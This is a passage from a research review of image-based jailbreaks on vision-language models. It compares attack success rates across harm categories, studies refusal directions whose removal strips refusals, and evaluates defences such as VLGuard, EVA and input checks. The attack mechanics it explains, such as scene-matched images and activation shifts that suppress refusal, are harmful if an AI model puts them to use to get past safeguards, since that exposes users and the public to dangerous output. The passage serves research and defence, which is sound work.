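Li and colleagues gave six models the 750 HADES requests in three forms: as text alone, with a blank image, and with the photograph chosen for the request's keyword, such as a picture of forgery for a request about forgery. The wording of each request was the same in all three forms.

| Model (March 2024) | Text alone | Blank image | Matching harmful photograph |
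|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.13% | 54.13% | 68.13% |
| LLaVA-1.5, lighter fine-tuning | 26.67% | 51.73% | 62.80% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.67% | 34.00% | 43.87% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.80% | 8.80% | 23.47% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.00% | 23.33% | 30.67% |
| GPT-4V | 4.80% | 3.87% | 7.20% |

On LLaVA-1.5, the attack success rate rose by 42 points. The blank image accounted for 28 of those points, and the photograph added the other 14, which is well outside sampling error with 750 requests. On MiniGPT-4, the photograph added more than the blank image did.

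Unlike a blank image, a photograph of forgery has content, the content is harmful, and it shows what the request is about. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to harmfulness, and they also found that the ASR rose as they revised generated scenes to make them more harmful. But those revisions may also have made the scenes depict the request more clearly. The comparison did not pair the forgery request with a photograph of a beating, which would have helped to separate harm from relatedness, or with an ordinary street scene, which would have shown how much any content adds.

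Hao and colleagues tested hate speech and fraud requests on MiniGPT-4 and a LLaVA model, comparing blank images, a fixed set of 12 pictures unrelated to any of their scenarios, and pictures generated to match the scenario. Blank images raised the attack success rate substantially, unrelated pictures raised it a little more, and matching pictures gave the highest rates. The paper shows the values only in a figure.

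These pictures were starting points for optimisation, so the result also depends on how well the optimiser worked from each one. An image generator made the matching pictures, but the paper doesn't say where the unrelated ones came from, so the two sets may differ in style and detail as well as topic. The matching pictures also matched the requests only loosely. A picture of a business meeting fits fraud in general but hardly any particular request about it.

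Hao and colleagues also argue that an image can match the request too closely. In one of their examples, a picture that openly showed the harmful act led to a refusal, which they attribute to the model recognising danger. In another, a picture of a panda failed with a request about tax evasion, and they suggest that the model ignored it because it had nothing to do with the text. Each explanation rests on a single example. The HADES photographs are evidence against the first, since they showed harmful things next to openly harmful requests and still raised the ASR above the blank-image rate on all six models.

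Chen and colleagues did not find the large effect of merely attaching an image in the newer models they tested. When they paired plain StrongREJECT requests with a harmless, unrelated photograph, the ASR fell from 1.3% to 0% on GPT-4o, from 0.6% to 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.3% to 0% on Qwen3-VL-8B and from 6.7% to 4.8% on Gemma-3-4B. It rose only on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, from 8.6% to 10.9%. If an adversarial image succeeds on these models, something other than the presence of a picture must therefore explain its success.

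### Swapping scenes under a fixed request

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues swapped scenes between requests and left the text unchanged. Each composite image had twelve tiles. Three showed parts of the request as text, and the other nine contained random noise, ordinary photographs, scenes generated for that request, or scenes generated for a different request.

The last two versions give the controlled comparison. Both use the same pool of scenes, but one reassigns them so that none of the 313 requests keeps its own. The images' average properties are nearly identical in the two versions. Pixel entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, was 6.62 bits in both, and the average file size was 114.6 KB with a request's own scenes and 114.7 KB after the swap. But the swap lowered the average CLIP similarity between image and request from 0.254 to 0.196, about the same as with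 noise tiles.

Each request got three attempts per version. If $a_k$ is the share of attempts on request $k$ that succeeded with its own scenes, and $b_k$ the share with another request's scenes, the effect of the swap is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{313}\sum_{k=1}^{313}(b_k - a_k)$$

On Qwen3-VL-8B, $\Delta$ was −0.119. To test whether chance could explain this, Chen and colleagues pooled the six verdicts for each request, randomly split them into two groups of three, and recalculated $\Delta$. They did this 10,000 times and never got a difference as large as the observed one, which gives a p-value of 1/10,001.

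The next table compares all the versions on this model. The rates for photographs and noise are derived from the differences Chen and colleagues report.

| Content of the nine picture tiles (Qwen3-VL-8B, October 2026) | ASR |
|---|---|
| Scenes made for this request | 23.2% |
| Scenes made for another request in the same category | 14.3% |
| Unrelated photographs | 13.9% |
| Random noise | 13.7% |
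| Scenes made for another request, usually in a different category | 11.3% |

The written tiles had a 13.7% success rate when surrounded by noise, so more than half of the composite's success did not depend on the scenes.

Chen and colleagues used the judge's ratings to break down the drop in ASR with mismatched scenes, and attributed about 54% of it to refusals. If the mismatched scenes had only confused the model, as could have happened in the HADES swaps, the drop should have come mostly from vague or irrelevant answers. The matching scenes therefore seem to have made the model more willing to answer, and perhaps also helped it understand the request.

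### The request or its category

The first swap mostly moved scenes between categories. A second swap, which moved scenes only within their own category, still lowered the ASR by 8.9 points, three quarters as much as the first. Losing the match to the particular request therefore seems to have mattered more than changing category.

The comparison with noise points the same way. At 14.3%, scenes from the right category but the wrong request did hardly any better than noise. If the noise version is the base rate, their retained gain is

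$$\frac{14.3 - 13.7}{23.2 - 13.7} \approx 0.06$$

If the base rate were the plain text request's 0.3%, the same scenes would have a retained gain of 0.61, but nearly all of that gain comes from the written tiles. The noise comparison is less well controlled than the swaps because noise also differs from generated scenes in entropy and file size.

The size of the category's effect is less certain. Among the swapped images in the first test, the ASR was 16.7% for the 50 requests whose new scenes happened to come from the same category and 10.3% for the other 263. The difference is 6.4 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 15.7), so changing category may have had no effect, or an effect as large as losing the match to the request. The two groups also contain different requests, some of which may have been easier targets.

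Neither swap separated close categories from distant ones. The nearest thing to a test of semantic similarity is an exploratory regression on the images from the first swap, in which composites with a higher CLIP similarity to the request did no better. A rise of one standard deviation in similarity changed the ASR by −0.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 2.1). However, the written tiles also affect CLIP's score for the whole image, which may hide differences between the scenes. Chen and colleagues also tried to vary the strength of the match with two sets of scenes, but the two sets produced almost the same gap in CLIP similarity (0.054 and 0.058).

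If scenes work by matching particular requests, transfer between categories should depend on which requests resemble each other. A scene of someone at a computer, made for an illegal activity request about hacking, might help with a malware request, while a scene made for a smuggling request would not. A cell in a category heat map would then average a few close matches with many poor ones. The MLAI comparison is harder to explain this way, since its pictures matched only the category and still did better than unrelated ones. The older models or the optimisation could explain that result.

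Swapping the images might also have lowered success by making the model more cautious, because scenes made for other requests were still harmful, only on the wrong topic. Caution is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the photographs and noise produced similarly low rates without showing anything harmful. The regression is still consistent with a small effect of caution. Success fell by 2.8 points (confidence interval 0.2 to 5.5) for each standard deviation increase in an image's similarity to the request its scenes were made for.

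Chen and colleagues describe a control that would help explain the low ASR with the swapped scenes, but they did not run it. The nine tiles would show harmless generated scenes unrelated to the request, such as a garden beside the permit request. If the ASR were as low as with the swapped scenes, that would mean the match matters. If it were close to the rate with the request's own scenes, that would mean off-topic harm suppresses answers. They left two other controls for later. One would use a scene generated from a harmless paraphrase of the request, and the other would use the original scene with a harmless restatement of the request. These would help separate the effect of a shared topic from the effect of how image and text fit together, which the study did not measure.

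### Results on other models

The next table covers all five main models. Only Qwen3-VL-8B showed a significant effect. The rates in this table come from one attempt per request, so those for Qwen differ somewhat from the three-attempt averages above.

| Model (October 2026) | Noise | Photographs | Another request's scenes | Own scenes | Change from swapping, in points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
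| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 24% | 17% | 29% | −12 (−17 to −6) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73% | 41% | 60% | 66% | −6 (−12 to 0) |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 85% | 86% | 81% | 84% | −3 (−8 to 2) |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 31% | 27% | 29% | −2 (−7 to 3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 32% | 26% | 22% | +4 (−2 to 9) |

Matching could still plausibly have a smaller effect on Gemma, but it cannot be the main influence, because noise produced a higher ASR than matching scenes. Blurring the unrelated photographs raised the ASR on Gemma from 41% to 55%, and scrambling them raised it to 61%. Gemma seems to answer more often when it can recognise less in the pictures. On a sixth model, InternVL3.5-8B, the ASR was 57% with the request's own scenes and 55% with another request's scenes.

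On Claude, the provider blocked 41.5% of the requests with matching scenes, 1% of those with swapped scenes and all of those with noise. The matching and swapped scenes came from the same pool, which suggests that the filter reacted to the combination of scene and request, but the logs don't record why it blocked any of them. Among the requests that reached the model, the ASR was 37.7% with matching scenes and 26.1% with swapped ones. This difference of about 12 points is close to the drop on Qwen, but it only weakly supports the same effect because the blocked requests may have differed from the rest.

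There was no sign that matching helps in a different layout, where one tile contained the whole written request and three others contained pictures. On Qwen, the ASR was 15% with matching generated scenes and 14% with random photographs. On Gemma it was 60% and 64%, and on GLM 86% and 89%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the swap because the pictures also came from different sources, but a general benefit from matching scenes would probably have appeared on at least one of the three models.

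Chen and colleagues repeated the swap on Qwen with 119 usable requests from another benchmark. The attack success rate fell from 34% to 28%, the same direction as the main result, but the test could reliably detect only drops of 13 points or more. They estimate that a replication would need 830 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect. On Gemma, the two versions tied at 45.8%.

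The original result also depends on the judge, since the study's two judges differ by up to 18 points, which is more than the effect of the swap. Humans did not check the verdicts in the swap experiment. The swap within categories does not independently confirm the result either, because it reused the same requests and scenes. Chen and colleagues correct for their 13 main tests, and the effects of both swaps remain significant. But they chose their rule for attributing an effect to one image property only after collecting the data, and they call for a replication with the analysis fixed in advance.

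Small choices in how an image is made can affect ASR more than its topic does. Gemma's ASR was 60% when the photographs had white borders and 41% when the same kind of photographs filled their tiles. This 19-point gap is larger than the effect on Qwen of matching the image to the request. A comparison that uses pictures from different sources, as the one in MLAI does, could easily include a difference of this kind.

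None of this tests optimised images, so the result is compatible with their nearly complete transfer between categories on MiniGPT-4.

### Similarity between written text and a picture of it

Another recent study reports a strong link between attack success and the similarity of image and text, but it measured a different kind of similarity. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, turned 1,000 adversarial text prompts into pictures of the same words and told each model to follow the instructions in the image. They varied the type size and distorted the pictures by rotation, blur and noise. For each prompt $p$ and its picture $I$, they measured the distance between the two embeddings:

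$$d(p, I) = \left\|\frac{v(I)}{\|v(I)\|} - \frac{u(p)}{\|u(p)\|}\right\|$$

Here $v(I)$ is the embedding of the picture and $u(p)$ that of the words.

Across 12 font sizes, the attack success rate (ASR) tended to be higher when the embedding distance was smaller. This held for all four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B. The correlations between distance and ASR ranged from −0.71 to −0.80 with the JinaCLIP embedding model and from −0.81 to −0.93 with another embedding model.

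The pictures always contained the request itself, so these correlations mostly reflect whether the model could read the text rather than how well the topics matched. When the text was 6 pixels high, the ASR was 1.2% on Claude and 15% on Mistral. At 10 pixels, it was 21.6% and 73.5%. Above that size, the distance kept shrinking but the ASR barely changed.

Each correlation uses only 12 averages, one per type size, so the two smallest sizes have a large influence. Without them, the published averages for JinaCLIP give correlations of −0.57 on Qwen, −0.13 on Mistral, +0.21 on GPT-4o and +0.80 on Claude. For legible text, a closer match was not reliably associated with more success.

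Distance also did not predict which prompts would work. Balakrishnan and colleagues grouped the prompts by the attack method that produced them. The group whose pictures were closest to their text, at an average distance of 1.07, never succeeded as images on GPT-4o, while a group at 1.12 succeeded 38.4% of the time.

As a measure of topic, CLIP similarity has the same weakness in Chen and colleagues' composite images. An image containing only the written request had an average similarity of 0.347 to that request, compared with 0.254 for the twelve-tile composite with matching scenes. But the text-only image succeeded on only 13% of requests on Qwen3-VL-8B, while the composite succeeded on 29%. Experimenters who use such a score to predict transfer between categories should therefore leave out any tiles that contain writing when they calculate it.

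## Shared and category-specific refusal inside the model

An adversarial image could work on many harm categories because the model refuses all of them in much the same way. Researchers test this by comparing activations, the vectors that each layer of a model computes for each token. Most of these comparisons use text-only language models, so the results apply to images only as far as a multimodal model's refusals come from the language model inside it.

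### The refusal direction

To find a refusal direction, a researcher runs some requests that the model refuses and some that it answers, records the activations at one layer and one token position, and subtracts the second average from the first:

$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for request $x$, $R$ is the set of refused requests and $N$ the set of answered ones. Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the refused requests average (5, 2) and the answered ones (1, 2), then $r$ = (4, 0), and only the first entry separates the two groups. The researcher can also remove the direction from an activation:

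$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. If the request to forge a parking permit had the activation (5, 3), removal would change it to (0, 3).

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed such a direction at every layer and token position of several chat models. Before the removal, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Afterward, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same method to two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Arditi and colleagues calculated only one direction per model, so their test could not show whether each harm category has its own.

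Most refused requests are harmful and most answered ones are harmless, so the difference between the averages can mix recognising harm with refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, 2025 work found a separate direction for each, reading one at a token in the request and the other at a token after it. In the 2025 work, a model could still represent a request as harmful after an attack had suppressed its refusal.

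### One direction or several

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that many different directions can control refusal in the same model. They searched for cones, which are sets of all the directions made by adding a few basis directions in non-negative amounts. They found cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, and tested each cone by removing 256 directions sampled from it. Every direction in a cone represents refusal in general, so the dimensions do not correspond to harm categories.

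In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (February 2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated separate directions for 11 types of request. These included several kinds of harm and some requests that models decline for other reasons, such as missing information. The researchers then removed each direction in turn and counted how many requests the model stopped refusing. The table shows four of the types. Its last two columns give the share of refused requests, pooled across seven content-policy types, that the model no longer refused.

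| Direction removed (text requests, February 2026) | Cosine with the crime direction, Gemma-2-9B | Refusals lost, Gemma-2-9B | Refusals lost, Qwen-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 1 | 17.8% | 57.0% |
| Hate speech | 0.917 | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.809 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Unqualified advice | 0.795 | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The cosines can make the shared component look larger than it is, because Joad and colleagues subtracted averages over the same pool of harmless requests from the averages for all four types. If the averages for crime, hate speech and harmless requests were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two refusal directions would meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5. Two types of request with nothing special in common can therefore have a cosine of about 0.5. The cosine for crime and hate speech is well above that, and the cosine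 for crime and incomplete requests, 0.402, is slightly below it.

Removing one category's direction usually left refusals intact, which seems to suggest separate refusal mechanisms, but the results depend heavily on which requests are averaged to compute the direction. Two of the directions came from the same general collection of harmful requests, WildGuardMix, but used different selection rules. On Gemma, removing one eliminated 2.5% of the content-policy refusals and removing the other eliminated 95.7%. On Qwen, the figures were 7.6% and 92.4%. A weak result for the hate speech direction may reflect an unlucky choice of requests more than a separate mechanism for refusing hate speech.

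The strongest evidence here for a shared mechanism is that the better direction alone can remove over 90% of refusals across crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics and other content-policy requests. Refusal in those categories must therefore depend on something they share. For requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, the same directions removed only 25.0% of refusals on Gemma and 75.7% on Qwen.

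Joad and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to look for shared parts. This second network breaks an activation into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each type of request, they listed the 1,000 features whose activity best separated refused requests from answered ones. In one middle layer of Gemma, any two of the four types in the table shared between 951 and 963 of these features. But crime and incomplete requests shared 848, which makes the higher overlap less impressive. The label given to a feature also depended on the examples used to interpret it. One feature appeared to mark requests about malware when the examples were about crime, and requests to translate an attachment when the examples were about unsupported tasks.

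### The part of an image's effect that weakens refusal

A March 2026 study applied the same kind of calculation to images. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, compared harmful requests that a model answered with harmful requests that it refused. Because both groups are harmful, the difference between them should say more about refusal than about recognising harm. If $\mu_{\text{ans}}$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the two average activations, the direction is

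$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{ans}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}}{\|\mu_{\text{ans}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

They then isolated what the image contributes by running each request twice, with and without it:

$$\Delta h = h(i, t) - h(t), \qquad s = \Delta h \cdot d$$

Here $i$ is the image, $t$ is the text and $h$ is the activation at the last token. The difference $\Delta h$ contains everything the image changes, including the model's representation of ordinary things such as a desk or a printer. The number $s$ is the component of $\Delta h$ along $d$, which Wei and colleagues call the jailbreak-related shift. Dividing $s$ by the length of $\Delta h$ gives a cosine, which can be compared across layers.

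On LLaVA-1.5-7B, they measured this cosine for four kinds of input. Explicit inputs state the whole harmful request in the text and add a scene, a written phrase or both. Implicit inputs put the harmful part in the image. Optimised inputs include images from HADES and other attacks that rotate, mirror or encode the picture. Benign inputs are ordinary questions about ordinary pictures. In the middle and late layers, the cosine was larger for successful attacks (typically above 0.3) than for refused ones in all three harmful groups, and it stayed near zero for benign inputs (typically below 0.1).

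A cosine of 0.3 means that about 9% of the squared length of $\Delta h$ lies along $d$, so most of what an image changes is unrelated to refusal. But 0.3 is still far more than chance would give, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

The study also tested whether this small part matters, by subtracting it from the activations whenever the cosine exceeded 0.2.

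| Input (LLaVA-1.5-7B, March 2026) | ASR | ASR with the shift removed |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit request, scene only | 77.3% | 12.2% |
| Explicit request, scene and written phrase | 84.9% | 12.4% |
| Implicit request, scene and written phrase | 67.0% | 35.3% |
| Explicit request, optimised image with scene and phrase | 76.1% | 11.3% |

Removing half of the shift lowered the ASR for explicit requests with both scene and phrase from 84.9% to 46.2%. Removing a component as large as the whole shift along a random direction left it at 84.2%. In the reverse test, Wei and colleagues took harmful requests the model had refused and added a shift as large as that of a typical successful attack. The model then gave harmful answers to 79.9% of them, compared with 1.6% when the shift was in a random direction. These two tests are better evidence than the curves, because successful attacks will tend to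 score higher on $d$ simply because of how $d$ is calculated.

Over half of the successful implicit attacks still worked after the removal, perhaps partly because the model does not recognise the harm when the text leaves it out. Wei and colleagues argue that the model does recognise the harm in explicit requests but still fails to refuse. In their data, activations for successful attacks formed a group separate from those for both refused and benign requests. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings, but the phrases counted as warnings included very general ones, such as a reminder that something is important to note. In *EVA*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) base a defence on the opposing view that attacks make harmful concepts look harmless to the model.

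The shift also rose with the ASR when the image changed. Wei and colleagues added noise to generated scenes in steps, and clearer scenes produced larger shifts and higher ASRs. They also ranked five generated scenes for each HADES request by CLIP similarity to the request, and the closer scenes again produced larger shifts and higher ASRs. Because the requests were the same at every rank, this is a fairly direct test of image-request relatedness. But HADES revises its scenes to make them more harmful, so the closest scenes may also have been the most harmful. Chen and colleagues found no link on Qwen3-VL-8B between attack success and a composite image's CLIP similarity to the request.

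LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and attacks succeeded less often on three newer models. With the same explicit requests, scenes and phrases, the ASR was 14.9% on Qwen2-VL-7B, 11.1% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% on Qwen3-VL-8B.

### How much the shift varies by category

Wei and colleagues calculated $d$ separately for each of the five HADES categories and used each direction to defend LLaVA-1.5-7B against attacks in the other four. If refusal worked differently in each category, a direction from self-harm requests should barely protect against financial crime attacks. Each row of the table is a target category, and the columns give the ASR that remained with each direction.

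| Target category | No defence | Violence direction | Self-harm direction | Animal abuse direction | Privacy direction | Financial crime direction | General HADES direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 92.0% | – | 13.0% | 14.7% | 14.3% | 15.2% | 14.0% |
| Self-harm | 80.0% | 7.6% | – | 10.6% | 9.5% | 10.2% | 8.7% |
| Animal abuse | 76.7% | 4.1% | 3.8% | – | 5.9% | 6.4% | 4.0% |
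| Privacy violation | 85.3% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% | – | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| Financial crime | 90.7% | 21.8% | 24.6% | 25.4% | 19.8% | – | 23.3% |

Every direction worked on every other category, achieving at least 96% of the general direction's reduction on the same target. Most of what lets an image weaken refusal on this model therefore seems common to all five categories. The 96% figure probably overstates how much the categories share, because an only partly correct direction may already restore most refusals.

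The remaining differences are small, but in every row the lowest ASR comes from a direction in the same group as the target. Li and colleagues described these groups for HADES images in 2024. One contains violence, self-harm and animal abuse, and the other contains privacy violation and financial crime. For example, privacy violation and financial crime are each the best source for the other. After subtracting each target's average, directions from the same group leave an ASR about 1.8 points lower than directions from the other group.

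No other division into groups of three and two fits the table better, but as with the original groups, this would happen by chance one time in ten, so the pattern is suggestive at most. The pattern comes from a different kind of measurement than the one that produced the original groups, but both measurements used HADES requests, so shared keywords could explain the pattern in both.

### Training a model to comply in one category

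Experiments that change the model itself also provide evidence of a shared mechanism. *Behind Harmful Compliance*, an April 2026 study by Kabir and Tiganj, trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests, each from one of six categories. The trained models complied in nearly all of the 16 categories tested. They averaged about 4.6 on a 1-to-5 scale of harmful compliance, and scored only slightly higher in the category they were trained on. The main exception was the version trained on privacy requests.

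The exception does not show that privacy is far in meaning from the other categories, because a version that learned less from its training would also comply less in every category. This corresponds to a weak row in a transfer matrix. The other versions all scored close to the maximum, which leaves little room for differences between them, and Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

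Their comparison of activations fits the broad effect, since versions trained on different categories resembled one another more than they resembled the original model. But the shared change may not be a loss of the refusal direction. In a related test, Kabir and Tiganj used the same training method on a mixture of categories. The resulting models complied with harmful requests even though they still rated them as policy violations and kept much of the original difference between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction. Restoring the original direction only partly repaired the models. Training can therefore spread compliance across categories by changing how the model acts on its refusal signal. An image may work differently because it doesn't change the weights.

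### An illustrative model of transfer

A simple linear model can show how broad transfer and an effect of similarity might coexist. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the model refuses a request in category $i$ when its activation scores high enough along a direction

$$w_i = a\,r + b\,c_i, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

Here $r$ is a refusal direction shared by all categories, and $c_i$ is specific to category $i$. Both have length 1, and every $c_i$ is at right angles to $r$. An image optimised against category $i$, with a limit on how far it can shift the activation, does best to push directly against $w_i$. If the limit is $\varepsilon$, the image adds $-\varepsilon w_i$ and lowers the score for its own category by $\varepsilon$. For category $j$ it lowers the score by

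$$\varepsilon\, w_i \cdot w_j = \varepsilon\,\big(a^2 + b^2 \cos(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

The terms that multiply $r$ by $c_i$ or $c_j$ are zero because $r$ is at right angles to both. The share of the effect that carries over is therefore $a^2 + b^2\cos(c_i, c_j)$, which is the cosine between $w_i$ and $w_j$. Gupta and colleagues derived the same kind of ratio for one attack on two models, rather than for two categories in one model.

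| Relation between categories (illustration) | $a^2 = 0.64$ | $a^2 = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 100% | 100% |
| Related, $\cos(c_i, c_j) = 0.5$ | 82% | 55% |
| Unrelated, $\cos(c_i, c_j) = 0$ | 64% | 10% |

In the first case, an image works broadly but works better on related categories. In the second, it hardly works outside related categories. In the first case, training one image on eight unrelated categories would raise its effect on a ninth from 64% to 77%, which would help explain universal images.

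The percentages describe how far the refusal score falls, and the ASR can look quite different. Suppose that, within each category, the fall needed to make the model answer a request is spread evenly from 0 to 1. With $a^2 = 0.64$, a weak image that lowers its own category's score by 0.5 has an ASR of 50% there, 41% on a related category and 32% on an unrelated one. An image three times as strong has ASRs of 100%, 100% and 96%. Similarity changes the fall in the score by the same proportion for both images, but it barely changes the strong image's ASR because that image makes the model answer nearly every request in all three categories.

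This account could reconcile some of the conflicting experiments. The optimised images that Niu, Sun and colleagues tested on MiniGPT-4 may have transferred almost completely because the images were strong, MiniGPT-4's refusals were weak or the shared part was large. The groups in HADES would then come from a smaller category-specific part, which is visible when transfer is less complete. The account also fits the text suffixes that Ball and colleagues studied, where similarity between requests had a small but real effect. These results don't identify $a^2$, and neither can the cosines that Joad and colleagues measured, because subtracting the same harmless average raises all of them.

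Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if the model is right, an image for illegal activity should transfer to malware as well as a malware image transfers to illegal activity, once the row and column effects are subtracted. A consistent difference between the two would refute the model. Broad transfer that survived the removal of $r$ would also refute it, because without the shared direction only related categories should affect one another.

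Some existing results count against it. On Gemma, the directions for crime and hate speech have a cosine similarity of 0.917. If a crime request's refusal depended only on the crime direction, removing the hate speech direction should lower the request's score about 84% ($0.917^2$) as much as removing the crime direction does. But removing the crime direction eliminated 17.8% of refusals, while removing the hate speech direction eliminated 0.6%. If the model refuses only when the score passes a threshold, a small difference in score could produce a larger difference in refusals, but probably not one this large.

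The model also assumes that an image adds the same shift to every request. This is doubtful for scene images, since the same pool of scenes worked less well on Qwen3-VL-8B after Chen and colleagues reassigned them to other requests. The assumption is more plausible for optimised images, and an experimenter could test it by pairing one image with requests from several categories and comparing $\Delta h$.

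None of these studies measured both category-specific refusal directions and a transfer matrix for images on the same model. A direct test would calculate $w_i$ for each category from text requests alone, record the predicted transfer for every pair, and only then make the images. If the predicted cosines did not correlate with transfer after subtracting row and column effects, this account of refusal would not explain why some pairs of categories stand out, though a shared refusal direction could still explain why images work so broadly.

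## What category transfer means for safeguards

Whether a safeguard built on one harm category protects against others depends on which part of an attack it acts on. A filter for images made for illegal activity lowers the attack success rates in one row of the transfer matrix, but images from other source categories can still get past it. Filtering requests or answers about illegal activity lowers one column, whatever image accompanies the request. A safeguard that restores refusal in general should lower the whole matrix. Optimised images transfer broadly on MiniGPT-4, and many categories seem to share a refusal mechanism, which suggests that this approach can work. But a safeguard can also do well on many categories because its makers trained it on all of them.

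### Safety training and model editing

Developers can train a model further to refuse harmful requests that come with images. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues compared their own defence, EVA, with VLGuard, which uses 2,977 examples for this kind of training. On requests from the text benchmark HarmBench, VLGuard lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR with HADES images from 38% to 0%. It also lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on a test of general ability from 56.9 to 46.6. The comparison left no category out of VLGuard's training data, so it doesn't show how well such training covers a new category.

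EVA changes a small number of weights directly. In each layer of the language model, one step multiplies a vector $k$, called a key, by a weight matrix $W$ to give a value $v = Wk$. Wang and colleagues treat some keys as signs of a harmful concept, such as hacking, and the value as what the model retrieves in response. For each harmful request, they find the most harmful word and average its key over several sentences. They do the same for the image token that receives the most attention from that word. They then calculate a value $v^*$ that leads to a refusal, and change $W$ so that the harmful key produces approximately that value. For a single key, the new matrix is

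$$W' = W + r\,k^{T}(C + kk^{T})^{-1}, \qquad r = v^{*} - Wk$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces and limits the effect of the edit on such text. It follows that the edit changes the value for some other key $k'$ by

$$(W' - W)k' = r\,\frac{k^{T}C^{-1}k'}{1 + k^{T}C^{-1}k}$$

The edit's effect on $k'$, relative to its effect on $k$, is therefore $k^{T}C^{-1}k' / k^{T}C^{-1}k$. If $C$ weighted all directions equally and the two keys had the same length, this ratio would be the cosine similarity between them. An edit made for forgery should protect against malware requests only if the two kinds of request produce overlapping keys.

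To test this kind of protection, Wang and colleagues edited models on one HarmBench category at a time and measured the ASR on all six: chemical and biological harm, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activities, misinformation and general harm. They attacked Llama-2-7B-chat with text suffixes and LLaVA-1.5-7B with HADES images. They report that, on both models, an edit on one category also lowered the ASR on others, but they give the individual rates only in heat maps. Edits on the full set of categories lowered the overall ASR from 42% to 0% on Llama 2 and from 38% to 0% on LLaVA.

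Wang and colleagues conclude that EVA recognises malicious intent in general, but greater caution about anything sensitive would produce the same result. The full edit hardly changed LLaVA's score on the test of general ability (28.3, against 28.5 before), so the edited model does not simply refuse everything. However, such a test gives little evidence of whether it refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as how parking inspectors spot a forged permit.

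They also plotted the keys in two dimensions and found that keys from different harm categories formed one overlapping cluster, both for words in Llama 2 and for image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This fits the formula, but a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that matter across thousands of dimensions. They don't report comparing these keys with keys from harmless inputs, which might fall in the same cluster. The image keys also come from a different model than the one used in the category test.

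EVA links every harmful key to the same short refusal, which may help it work across categories. On InternVL3.5-8B, this refusal lowered the ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 36.7% to 4.0%, while refusals written for each request lowered it only to 16.3%. A reply without a topic seems to help both a defender and the maker of an optimised image because the same words fit every category.

A safeguard that works across categories may still not work across different kinds of image. Wang and colleagues made one version of EVA using only generated pictures and another using only pictures of written phrases, then tested both on three kinds of MM-SafetyBench image.

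| Images used for the edit (May 2026) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: picture | Phrase | Both | InternVL3.5-8B: picture | Phrase | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11% | 40% | 51% | 14% | 48% | 48% |
| Pictures only | 0% | 18% | 13% | 3% | 36% | 16% |
| Phrases only | 10% | 0% | 40% | 13% | 2% | 39% |
| Both together (EVA) | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 6% | 3% |

The edit based on written phrases stopped nearly all the phrase attacks that had worked before, but it hardly affected attacks with pictures. A developer who tested it only on new categories of written phrases would overestimate its protection.

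A broader edit can also make the model less useful. EVA normally edits the key of one image token per example. On InternVL3.5-8B, editing the keys of three tokens lowered the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 3% to 0%, but the general ability score fell from 69.3 to 19.7.

### Checks on the input

An image-text consistency check rejects pictures that have little to do with the request, so it relies on attack images looking out of place. Hao and colleagues argue that scene images made for the request's category pass such checks easily. For example, a picture of a permit fits a request about forging one. They support the claim with single examples rather than a measured pass rate.

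Such a check would mostly stop images that came from another category. The transfer matrix would show low rates off the diagonal, so the safeguard might appear to have solved transfer. But the rates on the diagonal would hardly change, and an attacker could generate a new scene for each category. On Qwen3-VL-8B, where scenes that matched the request worked better than mismatched ones, the check would remove the weaker attacks and let the stronger ones through.

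Another approach is to look for images with an unusual amount of detail, regardless of their meaning. If this worked, it would apply equally to every category. In their October 2026 study, Chen and colleagues tested it on composite images by measuring the variety of pixel values in each tile and the size of the compressed file. Neither measure reliably separated the attack's tiles from harmless photographs of the same size.

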